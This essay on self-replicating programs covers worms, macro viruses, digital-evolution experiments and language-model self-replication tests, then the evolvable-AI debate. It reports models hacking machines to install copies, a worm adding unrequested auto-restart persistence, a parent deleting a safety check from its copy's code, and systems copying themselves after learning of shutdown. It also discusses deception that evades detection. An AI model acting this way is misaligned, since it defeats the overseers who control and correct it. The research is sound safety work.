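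In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the network address of a PlugX control server for $7. Sekoia's researchers had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, reported that more than 2.5 million addresses contacted the server within six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 doing so each day. They did not know the state of three other known control servers, so some copies may still have had operators.

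These figures count network addresses, because the worm doesn't assign IDs to the computers it infects. Several computers can share an address, and one computer can use many addresses over six months. The daily count is therefore a better guide to the worm's size than the total of 2.5 million. SecurityWeek also gives an average of 20,000 new infections a day, or about 3.6 million in six months. Since the daily count stayed near 100,000, either computers were leaving the network almost as fast as new ones joined, or many of the "new" infections were old ones with new addresses.

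A small addition to the growth equation shows how a worm can last for years in this way. Suppose that people clean a fraction r of the infected machines each day and that the worm can infect those machines again. If K is now also measured per day, the infected share changes at the rate

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a) − r·a

The worm dies out if r is at least as large as K. Otherwise the infected share settles at 1 − r/K, which is 20% when K is 0.05 and r is 0.04. A single cleaning campaign reduces the number of infected machines but leaves K unchanged, so the share climbs back to 20%. The equation is only a rough guide to PlugX, because flash drives do not reach computers at random, but the balance between new infections and removals matters in the same way.

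Sekoia found two ways to remove PlugX through the server. One used the worm's built-in deletion command, which cleaned the computer but not its flash drives. The other could also clean any infected drive plugged in at the time, but it involved changing files on people's drives. Neither could reach offline computers or drives that weren't plugged in. Because running commands on other people's computers was legally risky, Sekoia left the decision to national authorities.

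According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for Sekoia's records and ten carried out disinfections, mostly with the simpler method. They sent 59,475 removal payloads to 5,539 addresses. In the United States, the FBI deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks under nine warrants. It obtained the first in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The FBI counted at least 45,000 US addresses that had contacted the server since September 2023, according to Gizmodo's *The FBI Says It Made Malware Delete Itself From Americans' Computers*. Some computers must have appeared under more than one address, but the number cleaned is still small compared with the number of addresses seen. Aimé and Meslay called the worm "nearly unstoppable" because of how it spreads.

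Conficker, another worm that could travel on USB drives, lasted even longer. Purdue cyberTAP's *Haunted Networks, Ghosts in Machines* reports that it infected computers from 2008 to 2019, while the number infected fell from millions to about 500,000. It kept spreading during and after the four-year sentence served by one of its creators. These are round numbers from a short popular article. Conficker also had more help than PlugX, since its creators kept writing new variants to evade the authorities.

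Nothing in these accounts suggests that the worms represented their own survival. PlugX keeps checking for drives because its developers programmed it to, and it would check just as often if every drive it infected were about to be destroyed. It kept spreading after the operation it was meant to serve had ended because the copying code did not depend on whether anyone was still collecting the files.

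### Why worms rarely change by accident

A worm that lasts for years has more time to evolve, but it can evolve only if its copies inherit changes. Ray's 1991 paper on Tierra seems to contradict itself on whether worms could do this. Ray wrote that worms and viruses could copy themselves but "fortunately" could not evolve. A few pages later, he wrote that the most urgent reason to keep Tierra's programs in a virtual machine was that real machine code might evolve. He warned that evolving worms might be hard to eradicate because their genomes would keep changing.

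The first judgement was about existing programs, while the second was about what might happen if researchers tried to breed programs in real machine code. Ray thought the danger might never arise, because ordinary machine code is so brittle that it might not support much evolution, but he took the precaution anyway.

Error checking, like brittleness, is an obstacle to evolution. Computers routinely check data for errors when they send or store it, so few copies of a worm change. The fastest worms also have little time to evolve. Slammer needed only about 16 doublings to go from one machine to 75,000, whereas the populations in Avida's EQU experiment had nearly 16,000 generations. By the time a better variant of Slammer could have appeared, hardly any uninfected machines would have been left for it.

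In *Darwin inside the machines* (2011), Iliopoulos, Adami and Szor considered what malware, or harmful software, would need in order to evolve in Darwin's sense. Adami had helped to create Avida, and Szor had written a book on computer viruses. Like any replicator, malware would need variation, heredity and selection. Worms already face selection, because defenders remove the ones they recognise. But worms lack a steady supply of inherited changes that leave them able to copy themselves, which the designers of Tierra and Avida deliberately provided for their programs.

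### Accidental variants of macro viruses

The nearest thing to natural variation outside the laboratory occurred in viruses that infected Microsoft Word documents in the 1990s. These viruses consisted of macros, small programs that a document can carry to automate tasks, and they spread when people exchanged documents. The antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev described macro viruses that had changed by accident. Some copies had become corrupted, others had combined parts of different viruses, and some of these could still spread.

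Macros can survive such accidents more easily than machine code. A macro is a list of fairly high-level commands, so damage to one command may leave the commands that do the copying intact. A virus can also consist of several macros. If two viruses infect the same document and one copies macros by name, it may copy a macro that the other left under that name.

An altered virus that still copies itself passes on the alteration, so these cases show variation and heredity without a programmer making the change. They are the best evidence against the claim that viruses on real computers cannot evolve, but much weaker evidence of adaptation. For selection to have improved a macro virus, an accidental change must have made it spread further than the original, which could happen if antivirus software recognised the original but missed the altered copy. However, a damaged virus can also survive because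 the damage does not matter. Tierra's hyper-parasites, by contrast, depended on several inherited changes working together, and Ray could test how each program fared against its rivals.

Some viruses are written to change their own code. In his history of worms and viruses, Spafford quotes Fred Cohen's definition from the 1980s, in which a virus adds "a possibly evolved copy of itself" to other programs. A virus that disguises each copy differently fits this definition, but its author has written the method of disguise in advance. If every copy gets a new disguise, a copy that escapes detection does not pass its disguise on to its offspring.

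### Improvements by human authors

Malware has changed a great deal since the Morris worm, and people often call this change evolution. In *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, Smith (2014) compared 25 years of malware to ecological succession, in which one community of species replaces another. Smith attributed the succession to outside disturbances, competition between kinds of malware, and coevolution with antivirus software. These factors can affect which malware lasts, but they don't explain where new versions come from, and in the well-documented cases people wrote them.

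Code Red shows how much one revision can matter. In the first version, which appeared on 13 July 2001, each copy started its random-number generator from the same fixed value. Copies on different machines therefore tried the same addresses in the same order, and the worm never infected many machines. A second version appeared on 19 July with this mistake corrected and almost nothing else changed, and it infected more than 359,000 machines that day. A lucky mutation might have made such a change in a population of digital organisms, but a person made this one.

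Code Red II followed on 4 August. It exploited the same flaw as Code Red but was a new program, named after a comment in its code. Its author had it choose seven out of every eight targets from addresses near its own, which helped it spread quickly inside an organisation once past the outer defences. For a while it held back the original Code Red, but the two worms did not exclude each other completely. Over several months, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory recorded attacks by these two worms and a third, Nimda, and found about 20,000 machines that had carried two of them and 1,000 that had carried all three.

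Nimda, which appeared that September, spread in at least five ways. One was through back doors, openings that let others take control of a machine, which Code Red II had left on computers it infected. Tierra's parasites used their neighbours' code in a similar way, but Nimda's author had chosen to use the back doors, and the worm could spread without them.

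## Language models and chatbot texts that get copied

Worms on real computers rarely evolve, partly because nearly all their copies are exact. A language model that copies itself as a file has the same limitation. Language models are programs that predict the next piece of a text, and they store what they learn in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A computer copies weights as reliably as any other file, so a thousand generations of copies would all be the same model.

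Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, looked for ways of reproducing that leave room for variation. He had earlier helped to count the self-copying programs in Avida. He distinguishes five modes:

- A model copies its weight file. This is cheap and exact, so nothing can evolve.
- A model writes out a genome, a program that trains a new model to write out the same genome. Errors in the writing are mutations.
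- A model writes a program that copies the model's weights and changes a few of them at random. The weights are then the genome.
- A model generates a large amount of text and uses it to teach a new model, which inherits the genome and some of its parent's knowledge.
- A model copies its weights and trains the copy further on a collection of texts, which it also passes on with changes.

Hintze tested the second and third modes on tiny models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, and the fourth on a small commercial model. He did not test the fifth.

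### A genome that trains its offspring

In the second mode, the genome is a short Python program. A surrounding program, which Hintze calls the box, takes it through each generation:

1. The box runs the genome, which writes a second program, the trainer.
2. The trainer builds a new model and trains it to produce the text of the genome in response to the phrase "Let there be life!"
3. The box gives the new model this phrase and records what it writes. The result is the offspring's genome.

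As in von Neumann's machine, the description has two uses. The box runs it as instructions, and the model learns it as text to copy. The box also stops programs from reading their parents' model files, so only the genome passes from one generation to the next.

Variation comes from the way language models write. For every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible byte, and the box draws one at random. Training pushes the probability of the correct byte close to 1 but never all the way. If each of ℓ bytes has a small chance ε of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the share of exact copies is

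(1 − ε)ˡ

where the exponent l stands for the length ℓ. Hintze's first ancestor was 1,791 bytes long, and 43 of the 60 offspring he sampled over three generations were exact copies. That corresponds to about one error in 5,400 bytes.

The other 17 offspring failed to reproduce. One saved its trained model under a misspelled name, so the box never found it. To check whether harmless errors are inherited, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores. One error changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment. All 20 offspring of that mutant carried the change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those offspring.

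A large language model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the ancestral genomes, so selection did not create their ability to replicate. The model also ran the experiments, while Hintze gave the instructions and checked the results. He then asked other models to write a genome from a description of the box. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. None of the eighteen models he ran on local hardware succeeded.

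### Selection for accurate copying

Small errors easily break Python code, so Hintze put 48 "genes" in the comments of a new ancestor, where mutations would be safer. Each gene was a line of simple arithmetic, and together they set the model's size and how it was trained. The trainer skipped any gene it could not read, so an error usually shifted a setting slightly without stopping the program. Hintze chose settings that made the ancestor copy itself poorly, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

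He then let a population of 100 compete under a fixed budget of computation. If B is the budget, C the cost of training the model and R the cost of producing one offspring, a working model leaves

k = (B − C)/R

offspring, rounded down. B was 40 trillion operations and R was 1 trillion. The ancestor's training cost 15.6 trillion, so it left 24 offspring. The box pooled everyone's offspring and drew the next 100 at random, without scoring them.

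Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%, meaning the error rate fell from about one in 950 bytes to one in 33,000. Two mutations caused this, each by deleting a line break, which fused two genes into one unreadable line and disabled both. The first made the model slightly larger, and its carrier produced 12 exact copies out of 21 offspring, compared with the ancestor's 2 out of 24. It spread even though it reduced the number of offspring by making training take more computation. The second made the model learn faster and raised the number of exact copies to 21 out of 25 offspring. All 88 working programs in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

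This result comes from a single population that nearly died out, with only 7 to 12 working programs in each of generations 1 to 3. It shows that selection can improve a language model's copying, but not how reliably it does so.

An earlier run shows why fitness has to count lasting copies. The box chose parents by how little training they did. A mutant that had lost its genes hardly trained at all, so the box gave it 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population was extinct one generation later.

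### What selection preserves

Hintze also followed three single lineages for longer, each time continuing from the better or best of the offspring he tested. One genome carried a short story, another carried 100 facts, and a third carried a controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Only the controller's performance affected which offspring continued the line.

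The controller handled 47.5% of the blocks correctly at first and all of them after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. A controller without memory can handle at most 77.5% correctly, so selection had produced one that used memory. But the ancestor contained a mechanism designed to vary the controller's 64 letters while leaving the rest of the genome mostly intact. A conventional evolutionary search on the controller alone improved about as fast.

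Material that didn't affect selection decayed. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 fact lines had changed, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. The story shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. Even the copying code deteriorated in the lineage selected for its controller, because an early mutation that doubled the resources needed to make a copy didn't affect the score. In the story's lineage, where resource use affected selection, the resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold.

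### How selection can turn mutation off

In the third mode, the model writes a program that copies the model's weights and randomly alters some of them. Only the weights pass to the offspring, which then writes its own program. Hintze added a controller for the same block game and chose parents by its score, so he imposed the fitness measure in this experiment. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations.

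They adapted poorly, with average accuracy rising from 50% to only 57–60%. Most mutations that changed the program hit its copying code, which was much longer than the controller. At the highest mutation rate, where each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, 75 populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them.

Another twelve populations at that rate stopped mutating. In each, a change to the weights had led the model to write a comment mark in the line that made the mutations. Python then ignored the rest of the line, so every child was an exact copy of its parent.

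If mutation ruins one child in ten, a program that never mutates leaves 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as many working children as its neighbours. Selection favours it immediately, although its descendants can no longer adapt if conditions change.

Selection tends to lower mutation rates, but organisms cannot copy their genes perfectly, because greater accuracy takes more resources and selection in a finite population is too weak to remove the last small errors. Computer programs don't have these limits and can copy themselves exactly. Hintze tried to prevent freezing by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, but all 80 populations he ran under this rule died out.

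Hintze concludes that evolution in self-copying models may limit its own ability to produce further adaptation. A lineage that has stopped adapting can still keep copying itself for as long as its surroundings suit it. The result comes from models with 10,761 weights and a mutation rule that treated the copying code and the controller alike. Hintze leaves open whether someone could design a model that protects one and varies the other.

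### Why large models cannot yet teach their offspring

A large model knows far more than a genome can hold. Hintze used one of the smallest available, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights. Its makers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so repeating it would need

6 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³

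operations. A self-copying model would not have the original training texts either. It can only write new text and train a child to match its own predictions, and models trained this way tend to lose whatever is rare in the parent's output.

The child learned the genome well. With 2 billion tokens of teaching, 13 of 16 sampled offspring genomes worked, and 11 were exact. Its general knowledge was much poorer. Hintze measured this on seven standard tests as

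recovery = (child's score − chance)/(parent's score − chance)

so a child that only guesses gets 0 and one as good as its parent gets 1. The result was 0.36. The child also answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with the parent's 79.

Training that single child took about two days on a rented high-end GPU or three on a consumer one. Hintze estimates that 10 billion tokens would pass on about two-thirds of the parent's knowledge. Training a population of 100 such children would take four and a half years on one consumer GPU. More teaching might not close the gap, because his best-fitting curve levels off at a recovery of 0.41. However, a straight line fits the data about as well.

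He did not establish a lasting lineage. A genome written by one child trained a grandchild, but on only 100 million tokens, and none of the grandchild's offspring worked. The smallest model that could write a replicator also had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the model that was already expensive to teach.

The fifth mode is to copy the weights and train the copy further. This produces a variant of the original model without the need to train one from scratch, so it is the mode most relevant to the debate about evolvable AI.

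### Tests of self-copying on instruction

Several groups have tested whether language models can make exact copies of themselves without help. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first successes in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They told two models to "replicate yourself". One succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine of ten.

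The group then tested 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They counted a trial as successful if a separate copy was running on a second machine and responded to a greeting. Each model worked through a scaffold, a program that let it issue commands and read the results. The researchers gave it the credentials for the second machine but no instructions on how to copy itself. It had to transfer its weights and scaffold, install missing software, and start both the model and the scaffold. The larger models had two hours to do this, and the smaller ones had 40 minutes.

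Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best succeeded seven times each, and a model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded three times. Success correlated with general ability, as measured by a standard set of tests (a correlation of 0.69). The test covered only models with downloadable weights, because a model that runs on its owner's servers has no access to its weights and so cannot transfer them.

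*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests, which divide the problem into obtaining resources, getting hold of weights, installing them on other machines and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. This measure is generous because, if attempts are independent, a 7% chance of success on each one gives about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. RepliBench also did not require a model to complete all the parts in sequence. The institute later reported that success on its self-replication evaluations had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and that it had seen no spontaneous attempts.

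Unlike the Fudan test, the test by Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade Research required models to break into the second machine before copying anything to it. The target had one deliberately simple security flaw, no defences and a stored password. The researchers told the model which machine to attack and what to do there. They counted a run as successful if the copied model answered requests.

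| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
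| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Only the Qwen results are cases of self-replication. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Their results measure skill at the task, which rose steeply between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, released nine months apart.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each copy received the original instructions, and the researchers had made the next target reachable under the same name. In a larger set of tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The researchers started the later tests from copies that had already succeeded. At those rates, with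 a single attempt at each stage, about one chain in a thousand would succeed on all three machines.

A copy with a success rate of 33% would leave more than one working successor on average only if it made more than three attempts before someone removed it. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy might have time for that many attempts if it could find suitable machines. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle, since a target needs both a security flaw and enough GPU memory to run the model. They did not test whether a copy could find such machines.

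### The Toronto worm

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, built an experimental worm that used an open-weight language model to plan how to enter each machine. In each of 15 runs, they released it from one computer into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines and let it run for seven days.

On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4. The longest chains reached seven generations. Single attempts to take control succeeded only 44% of the time, but other copies could try again after a failure. Once a copy had control of a machine, it installed a new copy in 88% of cases, using tools the researchers had written for this.

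The network was unusually easy to infect, because every machine had at least one planted weakness and none had active defences. In the main runs, all copies also used a shared pool of GPUs outside the simulated network, so they could spread without setting up the language model on the machines they took over. In a separate test of that step, 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%) succeeded. The experiments therefore support the claim that such a worm can sustain itself, but the figure of 20.4 machines does not measure how well it would do so without the shared pool.

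One run, which Guan and colleagues excluded from their results, was more like the escapes of earlier worms. The researchers had accidentally packaged the network's administrative passwords with the worm, and it spread very quickly. After 80 hours they stopped the copies by hand but missed one. That copy still had the passwords, and its descendants spread through the network again.

### Capability and evolved persistence

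In all these tests, people instructed the models to replicate or spread, and the models chose actions that served that aim. Each new copy received the same aim. Programs in Tierra, by contrast, evolved behaviour that kept them in existence without representing any aim.

In two runs, the worm arranged for copies to restart automatically if someone stopped them, which nobody had asked it to do. Guan and colleagues suggest that it inferred this step from the general objective of keeping a copy running. The behaviour helps the copies persist, but a model's reasoning from an assigned objective explains it without any history of selection.

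These experiments had heredity but almost no variation. Every copy had the same weights. Copies in Palisade's tests differed in how the model had installed them, but that would matter to selection only if later copies inherited the differences. The Toronto worm came closest to inherited variation. In early experiments, a faulty safety check stopped new copies from starting on some machines, and several times the parent removed the check from the copy's code and tried again. If the copy passed on its edited code, its descendants inherited a change that helped them run on such machines. This would be variation by redesign, made by the worm itself. But a few edits do not show that one variant displaced another, and the worm had only a week and 33 machines in which that could happen.

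Other experiments test whether models try to copy themselves without being directly asked. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system successfully copied itself after learning, while working on another task, that people meant to shut it down. According to Air and colleagues, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) found that more than half of the tested models attempted self-replication under operational pressure. Both findings matter for predicting what models will do, but researchers constructed the situations, and training can produce this behavior without any competition between copies.

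As of late 2026, no one appears to have documented a self-sustaining population of language models outside a laboratory. Air and colleagues mention that Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a test environment, but it did not copy its weights. In November 2026, Hintze still described a model escaping and reproducing as a scenario to prepare for.

### Chatbot personas as replicators

A text can be a replicator too, if its wording affects how often it is copied. Chain letters are an old example. In a more recent one, which Guan and colleagues cite, Cohen and colleagues wrote a prompt (input text for a language model) that spread between AI email assistants as they retrieved and forwarded messages. The assistants copied the prompt but not the models' weights.

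Cohen and colleagues designed their prompt to spread. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described a possible replicator that arose less deliberately. Some personas, or characters that chatbots adopt in conversation, produce transcripts that prompt users to post them and use them again. If another chatbot reads a posted transcript, takes on a similar persona and produces a similar request, the text has reproduced. "Parasitic" fits because the text depends on users and models to copy it, though the word alone doesn't show that users are harmed.

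The evidence for heredity is strongest when users paste a text word for word, because any peculiarity in the wording passes to the copy, as "evs." did in Hintze's genomes. The evidence is weaker for the persona, which the model must create anew each time. People who hold similar conversations with the same model may get similar characters even if no text has passed between them. An experiment could test whether copying explains the similarity by starting some conversations with a posted transcript and others with an unrelated text on the same subject. Meaningless details that recur only after the transcript would be better evidence of descent than a shared theme.

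Selection is harder to establish. Transcripts that include a request to repost them may well be reposted more often than those that don't, which would make the request more common. But online posts show only the conversations that somebody shared. To show that the request made a difference, a researcher would also need to know how many private conversations contained it and were never posted. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for these personas.

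Selection can still act on these texts when users choose what to post for their own reasons, just as it acts on dogs when breeders choose which ones to mate. Wording that appeals to users can spread because it appeals to them. But if users rewrite the texts to make them more effective, the improvements would reflect the users' foresight, as the improvements in computer worms reflected their programmers' foresight.

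A chatbot persona may say it wants to survive even if nothing in the model represents that goal. A language model can produce such a sentence because it fits the conversation, and users may repost it because it moves them. The sentence could therefore become more common whether or not the model had the goal.

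## Whether selection could make AI systems act to persist

Language models have copied themselves in experiments because people told them to or researchers put them in situations that prompted it. Some researchers expect selection to produce similar behavior without such instructions or situations. If AI systems that act to stay in use leave more copies than systems that don't, they will become more common whatever their developers intended. Other researchers reply that people decide which AI systems get copied and have good reasons to choose obedient ones.

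### Evolvable AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made an early case for the first view in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, he argued that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because there are many AI systems, they differ in fitness, and people keep and copy some of their features more than others. Selection usually favours selfish behaviour, which helps its bearer and harms others. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for example among relatives or where others return favours. Hendrycks thought those circumstances were unlikely to apply to AI systems far more capable than humans.

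In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels developed the idea in *Evolvable AI*, an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). By evolvable AI they mean AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their argument has six steps:

1. AI becomes evolvable when systems make copies that inherit differences, and those differences affect how many further copies they leave. Researchers already use parts of this process. The article's abstract, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* reprints, mentions evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, agents that reward or deploy themselves, and AI systems that write code for software and robots.
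2. Evolution can happen in two settings. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario nobody does, and fitness depends on whatever happens to get copied, as in Tierra.
3. In an ecosystem, selection favours any behaviour that produces more copies, including cheating and deception. This doesn't require intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects. AI systems and people also need some of the same resources, so an efficient replicator would sooner or later take some that people depend on.
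4. Breeders can lose control. Farmers selected animals for traits that did not help them escape, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system to deceive people and reproduce without permission.
5. Imperfect control selects for escape. If people delete most self-copying systems, the survivors will be those that were hardest to find or delete, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria.
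6. AI could evolve faster than organisms do, because a system could pass on what it had learned and redesign its offspring instead of waiting for a useful mutation.

The three conclude that people must keep central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Their institute's press release, HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, describes the control needed as "absolute and complete". They also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing what gets rewarded so that deception brings no advantage. Szathmáry warned that if people fail to act, evolvable AI could replace or dominate humans in a new "major transition", a change in what evolves and in what it is made of. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight earlier transitions in nearly four billion years.

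Digital evolution supports the third step only in part. Parasites evolved in Tierra but do not arise in ordinary Avida, because a parasite needs access to something that other programs use to copy themselves, and ordinary Avida does not provide it. AI agents that shared tools, memory and accounts might have many forms of such access, but this has to be checked for each system.

The evidence for the fifth step is also mixed. Ofria's test in Avida selected for programs that evaded it, which fits the argument. But computer worms, whose copies are nearly always exact, have not developed resistance to antivirus software through accidental changes. Removal selects for escape only if some copies have differences that help them escape and they pass those differences on to their own copies.

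### The domestication reply

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in 2025. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but regard these as a bare minimum for natural selection. Using Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", they place evolving populations along several dimensions, from typical cases to marginal ones. Most computer viruses, for instance, are marginal because they reproduce at different rates but have no source of variation.

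Boudry and Friederich find that AI development differs from typical natural selection. Computers copy data very accurately, so it is unclear where variation would come from. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, which tangles the lines of descent. New systems may differ from old ones by large, planned changes instead of many small ones. Most importantly, engineers have some understanding of what a change will do before they make it.

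These differences make it harder to predict AI's future from the history of animals, but they do not all make AI safer. Bacteria also exchange genes between lineages, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. Large planned changes can produce in one step what mutation would take many generations to find.

Boudry and Friederich's main argument is that a competition in which only the fittest survive need not favour aggression, because "fittest" may mean the most useful and obedient. People have bred dogs for a long time, mostly selecting those that live peacefully with humans. Companies, regulators and customers similarly want AI systems that do as they are told. On this view, selfishness requires blind competition, in which no one chooses which variants reproduce.

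In the online essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry applies this argument to the PNAS article. He accepts the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios but denies that current research is moving from one to the other. The article's main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them and tests the result. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving programming problems. He is right that this is imposed fitness, because agents in the archive reproduce only through a procedure that the system's designers control.

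He also rejects the claim that selection for cognitive ability weakens control. Chess programs have improved for decades and now far outplay any human, yet they are no harder to control. This shows that ability in one domain does not bring a wish to dominate. The example is weaker evidence about systems that can write software and operate computers, because those skills, unlike skill at chess, could help a system copy itself.

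Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, offers a reason why present language models might lack a drive to survive. Organisms must constantly repair and feed themselves, and those that failed left no descendants. Selection has therefore given them internal signals of what helps or harms their survival, such as a taste for food and a dislike of bitter berries, so that an animal can avoid poison before it is harmed. Language models produce text for other people's purposes and do not have to maintain themselves, so Heylighen concludes that they have no motive of their own to survive or compete. But he attributes such drives to a history of selection, which leaves open whether AI systems with a similar history would acquire them.

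Boudry agrees that AI systems could become dangerous if they went "feral", meaning they reproduced without human supervision. He thinks this will probably happen at some point, by accident or through malice, and he supports measures to prevent it. But he expects an arms race like the one between malware and antivirus software, not a catastrophe, partly because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

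Digital populations are less reassuring. Parasites often wiped out their hosts in Barricelli's experiments and in Stringmol. Parasites and hosts that still exist are also a biased sample, since the pairs in which the parasite destroyed its host have disappeared. Malware is a better comparison, and Boudry notes that some viruses change their own code to stay ahead of antivirus software. But programmers wrote those viruses' method of disguise in advance. Defenders might find it harder to keep up with programs that could devise new methods themselves.

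### Whether a market acts like a breeder

Dog owners can decide not to breed from a dangerous animal. Hendrycks doubted that competing AI companies have the same freedom, and regarded the pressures of the AI market as a form of Darwinian selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that AI systems have no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and several groups select at different stages. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may select for engagement, and an attacker may select for the ability to break into computers. The market may also favor early release over safety.

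Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, even when nobody coordinates it. Farmers and dog owners produced the old varieties of crops and dogs without a central plan, and their differing tastes led in many directions instead of towards one dangerous type. He argues that if a company breeds a chatbot to be addictive, the harm comes from the company's pursuit of profit, as it does with cigarettes. Saying that the chatbot manipulates its users for its own benefit adds nothing, in his view, just as it adds nothing to say that poodle genes exploit people's fondness for fluffy dogs.

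This is a fair point about responsibility, but it does not settle which traits will spread. An equation that the biologist George Price published in 1972 makes this clearer. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it as a starting point for his own model. If copies keep a trait unchanged, the trait's average value z̄ changes in one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z)

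Here f is a variant's fitness, f̄ is the average fitness, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. An extra term covers changes during copying.

Suppose half of all AI assistants discourage users from switching to a rival product, and z is 1 for these assistants and 0 for the others. If businesses make 1.2 copies of each discouraging assistant for every copy of any other, average fitness is 1.1 and the covariance between z and relative fitness is 0.045, so the discouraging assistants' share rises from 50% to 54.5% in one round. After 13 rounds, it has passed 90%. The result is the same whether the businesses want the trait, don't notice it, or dislike it but care more about something that comes with it.

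People can also make the covariance negative by refusing to copy assistants that behave this way. Boudry and Friederich discuss nuclear energy and aviation as other risky technologies that developed under competition. Competition can reward safety when customers notice failures and avoid the companies responsible, but it does so less reliably when a product's faults are hidden or harm people who did not buy it.

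Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that AI companies are competing to make their models better aligned, or more likely to behave as people intend, and points to newer models' better results on alignment tests. If the tests measure behaviour in ordinary use, this supports the domestication view. But a population that had evolved to pass the tests, as Ofria's programs did, would also score better each year, so the scores alone are not enough to tell which has happened.

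### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published with a response in July 2026. In that response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stand by their claim that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. They argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them "phenotypically", by how they behave rather than how they work inside, and that tests of behaviour can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

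Tests can miss failures that are rare but still likely to occur in wide use. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses. There is about a 90% chance that 10,000 independent tests would find no failures, but we would expect about ten in a million uses.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes this risk but answers that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That precedent is reassuring about whether breeders can get the traits they see and want, but less so about rare failures. One bad dog does limited harm, while a model's developers may run thousands of copies with the same fault.

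The reply also argues that deception, whether it evolves or emerges from training, gives AI systems leverage over people and could help the systems gain the ability to replicate. Boudry objects that only something with a stake in the outcome can deceive in the biological sense. A moth doesn't know its wing patterns are misleading, but they help its genes get copied. He thinks a language model that writes something deceptive is usually continuing a story, and that the deception has no effect on the model's future copies. When developers notice such behaviour, they train against it.

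If developers remove only the deception they notice, a model's success at hiding deception may affect which version they copy. That would give deception the feedback that Boudry says is missing. Neither side presents evidence that deceptive models have outcompeted honest ones over several generations.

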